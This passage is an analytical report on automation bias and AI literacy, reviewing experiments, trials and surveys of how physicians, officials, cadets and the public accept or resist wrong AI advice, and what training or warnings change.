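People who know more about AI may judge their own work with it less accurately. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants overestimated their scores by four points on average, and those with higher AI literacy assessed themselves less accurately.

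Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question. They seem to have accepted its first answer even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. HIIT's piece of the same title reports that Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems. Someone can know how a language model is trained without habitually testing its answers.

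The researchers did not assign people to receive literacy training, so the finding does not show that training causes overconfidence. People who are confident with technology may learn more about AI and also rate their own performance highly. Overconfidence about a total score also may not lead to more errors, although someone who expects to be right has less reason to check.

Other evidence on literacy is mixed. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students who depended heavily on language models were more confident in their own abilities, but this link was weaker among students with higher AI literacy. AI-literate students who used the models intensively were also more likely to think that AI made their writing original. Each of these differences explained less than 1% of the variation between students. Romeo and Conti report that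 explanations of AI output can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. They conclude that getting users to engage with the output and verify it independently is more promising.

An agency could learn more from a test with real cases than from a literacy questionnaire. Before and after a course, it could ask officials how sure they are of each decision, then check whether the decisions were right. If their confidence rises by more than their accuracy, the course has caused overconfidence.

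### Whether online participants had reason to check

Most of these participants were paid to take part and had nothing to lose if they were wrong. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), another online experiment on machine-learning advice, acknowledges that its researchers couldn't ensure that participants paid attention, and that people might behave differently when their decisions have real consequences.

The pay supports this objection. The researchers offered £3.80 for an expected half hour, plus five pence for each correct decision. At that hourly rate, five pence pays for about 24 seconds. A participant who spent another minute on a review would earn less than the hourly rate for that minute, even if it guaranteed the right answer. The researchers also excluded 90 of their 324 recruits for failing attention checks, and those who remained were probably more careful than the average recruit.

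Cabrera and colleagues paid no bonus. They defend this by noting that their unaided participants judged 56% of hotel reviews correctly, compared with 51% in an earlier study that did pay one. This suggests that a small bonus matters little, but not that a caseworker whose decision could make a family homeless would behave the same way. Paying participants for accuracy did not solve the problem in the ChatGPT experiment either.

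Participants' low motivation could make training look less or more useful than it would be in an office. Participants may ignore a lesson that a conscientious official would apply, but officials may already check the cases the lesson covers, so it would add little. Officials also have backlogs, and may have no more time for each case than an online worker does.

The tasks may matter more than the pay. A participant who doubts the AI's judgment of a hotel review can only reread the review, while a caseworker can check the payroll record. The woodpecker result suggests that teaching people where a system fails should help more when they can find the right answer once they know where to look.

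Experience with the work could also matter. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined 37 studies of AI assistance and found too little testing with the systems' intended users. Experts relied less on explanations of individual recommendations because they could often decide from the raw data. They might therefore show less automation bias on tasks in their own field, but studies of experts have produced conflicting results on whether they show the bias.

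Researchers could separate these influences by giving caseworkers and online participants the same lesson, using real closed cases with full records, and randomly varying the reward for a correct decision. If the lesson helps only when the reward is high, the existing experiments underestimate what training could do for motivated officials. If it helps caseworkers at every reward level but not the online participants, people probably need to know the work to use the lesson.

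## Randomised trials with physicians trained in AI

Trials with physicians avoid some of the weaknesses of experiments with online participants. Physicians know the work, can check advice against a patient's symptoms and test results, and answer for their mistakes in their clinical work. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards, which holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Researchers in Pakistan have tested physicians who had taken a formal course on language models. Such a course is closer than a short online lesson to what the rules for officials require. However, the physicians worked on written cases, so their mistakes harmed nobody.

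### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran its main trial between June and August 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, along with conventional medical resources.

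Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received.

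| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the harm done by wrong recommendations, because half of the cases contained no error. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, physicians lost an average of about 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the top-choice diagnosis in those cases. According to MedPath, the top-choice score gave full marks for the most accurate diagnosis, half marks for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong answer. Since a case could lose at most 100 points, an average loss of 37 means that the errors worsened the diagnosis in at least 37% of those cases.

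NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. Those who read the wrong advice therefore probably accepted it more than 37% of the time.

The trial had no group working without AI. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14-point loss as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice. Trained physicians did worse with partly wrong advice than with unaltered advice, but they might still have done better than with no advice.

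### How much the training helped

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or twice as many.

The same group's earlier trial also did not measure the effect of training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the researchers trained 60 physicians and then randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, those with access scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Qazi attributes this gain to the AI literacy course, but both groups took the course and only one had GPT-4o, so the trial measured the effect of access among trained physicians.

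That trial also suggests that physicians still used good AI advice poorly after training. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, perhaps because the physicians rejected correct answers or wrote poor prompts. Yet physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the group's university. Qazi said the AI seemed to have missed warning signs and contextual details in those cases. Simply telling physicians to follow the AI more often would have lost some of those correct judgements.

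Comparing the results with those of other trials doesn't isolate the effect of training either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) also compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had conventional resources, but in the United States and with an earlier model. Any difference between its results and those from Pakistan could come from the physicians or the model as easily as from the course.

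Other studies have measured physicians before and after a course. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* found that radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists, interpreted brain scans better with a language model's help after a ten-minute tutorial. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists scored higher on a competence test after a course. The share who thought that AI, used well, was more than 80% accurate also nearly tripled. Even if that belief is justified, it could make a physician less likely to check a wrong answer.

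A course focused on errors may have the opposite effect on trust. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which medical residents compared a language model's outputs for a fictional patient and learned a method for judging them. The share of residents concerned about inaccurate AI predictions rose from 70% to 89%, and the share confident in appraising AI output rose from 60% to 80%. The surveys did not test whether residents could find an error. Residents who become both more worried and more confident might catch more wrong advice, reject more correct advice, or both.

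Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, measured decisions after a lesson, though with students rather than physicians. They gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. After consulting it, 65 students were more accurate, 26 were less accurate and 94 were unchanged. Those who had done worst on their own improved most.

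The students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. Those whose accuracy fell and those whose accuracy rose both rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. Every student attended the lecture, so we can't tell how many further mistakes it prevented, if any.

Medical experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI product cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts were less susceptible to wrong advice. A physician who can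 recognise the right diagnosis needs to know less about how the AI fails, although even the very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned physicians to AI training or no training and then given both groups wrong advice. To run such a trial, researchers could test a random half of the physicians before the course and the other half after it, using the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. If scores varied as much as in Qazi's trial, about 60 physicians would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect. The researchers would need to score responses to right and wrong recommendations separately, because a course that taught physicians to use correct advice could raise the average without helping them resist errors. A third group could practise on planted errors, since exposure to failures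 reduced some mistakes in the simulator experiments.

### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues next tried warning physicians during diagnosis. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to receive ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a warning. Each physician again had six cases, and the advice for three of them contained deliberate errors.

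The warning had two parts. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, displayed above the recommendation. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating for the particular case. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry of the same title explains how the researchers planned to calculate it:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
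2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard questions, orange if it is at or above that figure but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

The table gives hypothetical examples for a model with a test accuracy of 90%.

| Confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 100%, 100%, 75% | 91.7% | Orange |
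| 95%, 80%, 70% | 81.7% | Red |

Averaging reduces the influence of any one badly calibrated model, but it can also hide a justified doubt. In this example, if two models give 100% confidence, the light turns red only if the third gives less than 70%. One of the three models also gives the advice, so it may approve its own mistakes, and models from other companies may make the same ones.

Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. If all of the benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in each. The published summary doesn't report those cases separately, so it isn't clear how much the warning reduced acceptance of wrong advice (a), or whether it also changed rejection of right advice (r).

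The two trials used different models and physicians, and the second had no group that received only correct advice, so comparing its 7.6-point gain with the 14-point loss in the earlier trial does not show that the warning undid half of the harm. The researchers also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for the improvement.

The traffic light probably matters more, judging by a trial of a general warning. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) tested such a disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students and found it ineffective. Like an overall accuracy figure, the disclaimer doesn't show which answers to check. General warnings may still work in some settings, as Kupfer and colleagues found with job applications.

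Other cues shown with an answer can mislead physicians about its reliability. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 pairs of physicians' answers, with and without a language model. Answers improved nearly five times as often as they worsened. When the physician and the model initially disagreed, the physician's response depended heavily on whether the model gave a supporting citation.

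| When physician and model disagreed | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong: adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right: resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians seem to have treated a citation much like a green light. Answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. Still, a mark of reliability can reduce r and increase a at the same time, as could a traffic light that showed green beside wrong advice.

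### Withholding doubtful advice

A system can also hide advice that is likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients from 45 real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI model scored the likelihood of each condition.

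Each clinician first decided three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction the system withheld. The table covers the conditions for which the system flagged a prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
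| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's mostly wrong predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction for a condition to mean that the patient didn't have it. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

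The clinicians had been told otherwise. Before continuing, those in the second group had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves. A caseworker might similarly read "no assessment" beside an applicant's earnings as a sign that the earnings are in order.

Clinicians with some experience of AI were less affected when the system withheld predictions. Among the 78 who had used a clinical decision-support tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. The experienced group was also older and had a larger share of men and of physicians (rather than nurse practitioners and physician assistants), so experience may not be the cause. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might reduce these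 errors.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness in the later cases could have affected the comparison with unaided work. The test favoured selective prediction because the researchers used the known diagnoses to make the system withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A system in use would show some wrong predictions, because the correct diagnoses would not be known in advance.

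### Warnings or prior training

These trials don't establish whether warnings work better than training beforehand. There is direct evidence from a randomised comparison that the traffic light helps, but none that the 20-hour course does. However, every physician who saw the traffic light had also received AI training, and untrained people might ignore or misunderstand the light.

Like the on-screen descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues tested, a warning doesn't rely on people's memory. Its usefulness depends on how well the software detects errors and how common they are. Let s be the share of wrong recommendations that turn the light red, and t the share of right recommendations that do so. With e again as the share of advice that is wrong, the share of red lights that are justified is:

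e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)·t)

Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights would be justified, compared with 30% in a clinic where 5% are wrong. Physicians in the clinic might stop paying attention to the light because most of its warnings would be false alarms. The traffic-light trial may therefore overstate how well the same warning would work in everyday use.

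In that clinic, the light would also miss ten of the 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. Physicians could catch those only by using their own knowledge, which is a reason to teach them about the failures that the software detects badly. A course limited to those failures can be short, and an agency can revise it when the software changes.

Warnings may teach people too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that rated clinicians' work red, yellow or green during real visits. Over time, the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool alerted them. Those who most often left red alerts unresolved had slipped back by the end of the period, and the researchers suspected they had disengaged. The alerts concerned the clinicians' own errors, so the study doesn't show that people learn an AI's failure modes this way.

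Physicians were more likely to defer to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A hospital could ask physicians to record a diagnosis before the recommendation and its traffic light appear. This would take extra time in every case, but it wouldn't need software that can detect errors.

Legal risk may weaken the effect of both measures. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers found physicians who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A physician who has learned to doubt the system may therefore still follow it. A red light in the patient's record would help justify overriding the advice, but a green light beside a wrong recommendation would make overriding it harder to defend.

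## Experiments and surveys with officials and officer cadets

The physicians in Pakistan had all taken the same 20-hour course, but many officials use AI without such preparation. By the end of 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 17% in spring 2023, according to Makridis in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*.

### Use, training and knowledge

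Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which Google sponsored, surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. It found that 74% used AI and that most of the adoption had happened in the past year. In the United Kingdom, which the index ranks among the better countries for education, 37% had received some form of AI training. If British public servants use AI at about the ten-country rate, at least half of the users there have had no training.

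The survey asked how people felt about AI, not what they knew about its failures. Three-quarters of the British public servants with training found AI easy to use. Across the ten countries, 91% felt confident using it where they had clear rules and support, compared with 45% where they did not. Public First argues that clear rules help people avoid mistakes, but it did not count mistakes. The closest it came was asking leaders for their opinion of junior colleagues' use of AI, which 62% reported was ineffective where rules and support were weak, compared with 13% where rules and support were strong. The law-test experiment with ChatGPT showed that confidence is a poor measure of accuracy.

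Some training also has little lasting effect. In workplaces where a course was compulsory but staff saw it as an afterthought, 32% still gave "not knowing where to start" as a barrier to using AI.

In Apolitical's *What is top of mind for public servants in 2026*, 39% of respondents named AI training as their top request. Apolitical runs courses for public servants, so its respondents may be keener on training than most. A Hoover Institution survey found that a quarter of civil servants used generative AI for work, and concluded that employers would soon need training programmes and rules for responsible use.

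Less is known about legislators. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of Ohio's legislature. Most used AI in their own work, and only 3% thought people should avoid it, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. The reported results don't cover training, and the 40 members who chose to answer may not represent their colleagues.

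Direct tests of knowledge are rarer than surveys of opinion. Kahn and colleagues gave cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, two quiz questions about AI, one of which asked them to pick out the main types of machine learning. Only 14% of the cadets answered both correctly, compared with 0.28% in an earlier survey of about 9,000 members of the public. A cadet could answer both questions correctly without knowing where a targeting system fails.

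### What makes senior officers trust a system

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey on what would make senior officers trust military AI. The respondents were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for the most senior posts. Each read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it from one to five. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, its purpose, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. This design shows how much each feature affects trust when several change at once.

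On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, equivalent to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, and trust in the systems that caused the most deaths averaged 0.47. Officers also trusted AI more when international rules governed it, but whether China or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

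These officers were not inclined to trust AI blindly. One wanted accuracy above 95% before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. But the survey listed how precise each system was. A commander in a real headquarters has to learn that from a test report, a supplier or experience, and may be misinformed.

The survey also didn't ask officers to accept or reject any recommendations, so it can't show how many errors they would make. Trust and behaviour can diverge, as in the Berlin simulator, where trust recovered after a failure while checking stayed high. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable responses, and the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could reach easily.

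### Advice that matches an existing view

Officials may judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested this with predictions about teachers. Participants read a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first two experiments used members of the public, and the third used civil servants.

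None of the three studies found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. The researchers took this as a lack of automation bias, but their test was narrower than the usual definition. It would have missed people who gave too much weight to both the algorithm's and the expert's predictions.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern.

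The researchers suggested that the officials did better because the childcare benefits scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The officials took part soon after the scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. If the researchers are right, learning about one notorious failure improved the officials' judgement, at least in an experiment. But nobody tested the same officials before the scandal. Civil servants might always have differed from the public on this task, or they might have guessed what the experiment was about.

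In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which recommends where or how to direct police work. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust.

An experienced officer who questions a recommendation only when it conflicts with a hunch will reject bad advice if the hunch is right. If the hunch and the recommendation are wrong in the same way, the officer sees no reason to investigate. Teaching officers how the system fails would help in the second case only if it persuaded them to check advice they already agreed with.

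An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose a housing office's software wrongly recommends refusing 50 applicants, 25 of them from one minority. If caseworkers accept 60% of the wrong recommendations for the minority applicants and 20% of those for the others, they accept 40% overall. Training that cut the second rate to zero would lower the average to 30%, but 15 minority applicants would still be wrongly refused. An office therefore needs to count accepted errors separately for each group.

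### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment in this area tested whether general knowledge of AI changes how people respond to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

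Participants first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst that the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in training. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether each piece of advice was right or wrong.

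Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They predicted that people with no background in AI would avoid its advice, those with a little would rely on it too much, and those with a lot would do neither. They measured background through a quiz, experience with programming and AI applications, and general familiarity with the subject. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how likely people were to change their answer after AI advice.

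| Type of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve bends as predicted, but it includes every change of mind after AI advice, so it doesn't distinguish people who corrected a mistake because of good advice from people misled by bad advice. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more bad advice, ignored more good advice, or both.

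A further analysis by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that knowledge of AI did help some people. They counted how often participants who had done badly during practice changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. Changes to the right answer made up about 50% of the total among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. This is better evidence of good judgement than the curve, although people who know about AI may also have paid more attention to the pictures.

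The upper end of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly, and they made about 110 decisions with AI advice between them. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so their results can't show that a short course would move officials towards the peak, or that a longer one would move them past it. The results do give agencies a reason to test people after an introductory course instead of assuming that a little training is better than none.

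Members of the public also did poorly at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by following an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so they are more justified in following it than an official who can check the answer.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to West Point cadets. They invited all 529 students in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

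The results suggested that cadets rely on AI less than the public does. The researchers had thought this might happen because cadets' education covers military technology and its responsible use, and because cadets expect to use such systems in combat. They had also thought cadets might instead rely on AI too much, because the military values speed and most officers lack technical knowledge of AI.

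The error analysis covered only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer. "Automation bias" meant changing one's answer to match wrong advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to match wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these decisions | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Adjusted share of decisions with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
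| Counted as ignoring right advice, share of all decisions | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of error rates differ mainly because they are based on different decisions. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all decisions with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and there was no error to follow. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of 870 decisions, all with wrong advice. Since about half of the advice was wrong, doubling the first pair gives about 18% and 8%, almost the same as the adjusted rates. Adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI changed the rates little.

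The adjusted rates are the better guide to how people handle wrong advice. Wrong advice misled cadets about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the public's, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

These rates cover only errors that the advice caused. If a cadet had already misidentified an aircraft and kept that answer after receiving wrong advice that agreed with it, the error did not count as automation bias, though a commander would still have a wrong identification.

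### Did cadets ignore as much good advice?

The groups seem almost identical in how often they ignored correct advice, at 44% and 45%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice, but these figures probably do not measure that willingness.

About 258 of the cadets' 516 decisions would have come with correct advice. The researchers counted 229 decisions as "algorithm aversion", which is 89% of the 258. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected that many correct recommendations, given that they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly by themselves. The count seems to include cadets who were right at first, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

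The rate of wrongly overriding right advice, r, should cover only people who ended up with the wrong answer. If first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, cadets would have needed correction in about 59 of the 258 decisions, and they changed their answer in 29, or half. The public would have needed correction in about 382 of 796 decisions and changed their answer in 78, or a fifth. On this rough estimate, cadets also made better use of right advice than the public did.

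That estimate is uncertain. If ten fewer of the cadets' decisions had come with correct advice, the share of mistakes they corrected would fall from half to a third. Their first answers may also have been less accurate under time pressure than in practice. The researchers could settle the question from their existing data by counting only decisions in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

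### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but say they can't prove it. West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random, and the cadets who volunteered for the study may have been more conscientious than those who did not.

Another possible explanation is that cadets resisted wrong advice because they could identify the aircraft or took the exercise seriously. The young, university-educated members of the public got only 52% right in practice, about what they would have scored by guessing, even with a guide to the aircraft's features and unlimited time. Many of them may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict errors, but these scores were based on only five pictures and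 are a crude measure of skill and effort.

Measured AI background did not predict errors in the model. This counts against the idea that learning about AI protects people from errors, but does not rule it out. The model tested for a steady rise or fall in errors as AI background increased, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey. The measure also covered programming, AI applications and general familiarity, but not lessons about how decision-support systems fail, which might matter more.

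Compared with the public, cadets changed their answers 5.6 percentage points less often after advice from an AI and 5.0 points less often after advice from a human analyst. Lessons about AI should have mainly affected responses to the AI's advice. The similar gaps suggest that cadets were harder to sway in general, perhaps because of their skill, confidence or military training.

One result fits the idea that cadets had learned to judge a system by its record. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% of those from one described as still in training. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it didn't help. In a real unit, paying attention to a system's testing should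 help, provided that the test results are sound and reach the people who use the system.

The two surveys also took place three years apart, the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and because the average person still knows little about AI. But the surveys measured how people responded to AI advice, which could have changed as chatbots became widespread between the two dates. The public leaned towards agreeing that AI is more accurate than people, while cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing, and some of that difference could come from the timing.

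A randomised experiment at West Point could separate these explanations. Half of the students in the course could take a lesson on the failures of an aircraft-identification system before the test, and the other half after it. The 2025 design would be too small for this, because each cadet faced only about one wrong AI recommendation in the easier rounds. If all five of those rounds included AI advice and half of it was wrong, about 440 cadets would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 8% to 4%. The number needed would be somewhat higher, because this estimate treats several answers from the same cadet as independent.

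Such an experiment should also include missed warnings. The 2025 test measured only commission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. In the Berlin simulators, people who had encountered false diagnoses did not get better at watching for faults the aid missed. Cadets who are good at rejecting a wrong label might likewise fail to notice an aircraft the system never flagged.

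### From the experiment to everyday use

The error formula, e·a + (1 − e)·r, shows how much the cadets' advantage would matter with a real system. In the experiment, e was about 50%, far too high for a system in service. The 9.0% and 3.9% are values of the first term, e·a. The adjusted 18.2% and 8.3% are estimates of a that exclude people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The published counts do not give r.

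The table applies the adjusted rates to systems of different accuracy. The last column shows how much more often cadets would have to override correct advice for their advantage to disappear.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Public: errors from wrong advice per 1,000 decisions | Cadets: errors from wrong advice per 1,000 decisions | Rise in r that would cancel the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
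| 50% | 91 | 42 | 9.9 points |
| 20% | 36 | 17 | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 9 | 4 | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 0.1 points |

With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, halving the rate of accepted errors prevents five mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A rise of half a percentage point in r would undo that. Even if the study's measure of ignored advice were good, a sample of this size could detect only differences between the groups larger than about four percentage points. The experiment therefore can't show that cadets would make fewer errors overall with an accurate system, although the rough estimate of how they used correct advice gives no reason to expect that they would make more.

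The calculation treats every misidentified aircraft alike. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy could lead a crew to shoot it down, while mistaking an enemy for a friendly aircraft could let an attacker through. Kahn and colleagues did not report the two mistakes separately, so their results don't show whether cadets were better at avoiding the one a commander would fear more.

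## Records of officials using deployed AI systems

Kahn and colleagues knew the correct identity of each aircraft because they had chosen the pictures. Researchers who study real decisions must establish afterwards whether the advice or the decision was wrong. Most of their evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where many counties use risk scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

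### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool uses government records about a family to produce a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, another estimates the chance of a further report, and the worker sees the highest score that any child receives from either model. A placement score of 18 or more also triggers a flag, and the worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate the family. The county's human services department says the county wants to miss fewer children in danger and make fewer intrusive visits where maltreatment is unlikely (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

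For part of the tool's first 17 months, a technical fault made the software read some database entries as zero, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. In this study, "wrong" means miscalculated, which is separate from whether the score was accurate about the child.

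The researchers examined 11,802 reports in which the law left the decision to the worker. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all flagged families, but 57% of those the software flagged by mistake.

The second comparison shows that workers followed wrong flags less often than right ones, but it doesn't show that wrong flags did no harm. Testing that requires comparing wrongly flagged families with similar families who had no flag. A later paper by the same researchers, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), makes this comparison. It compares cases with the same recalculated score, allowing for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. The table converts the paper's results into odds.

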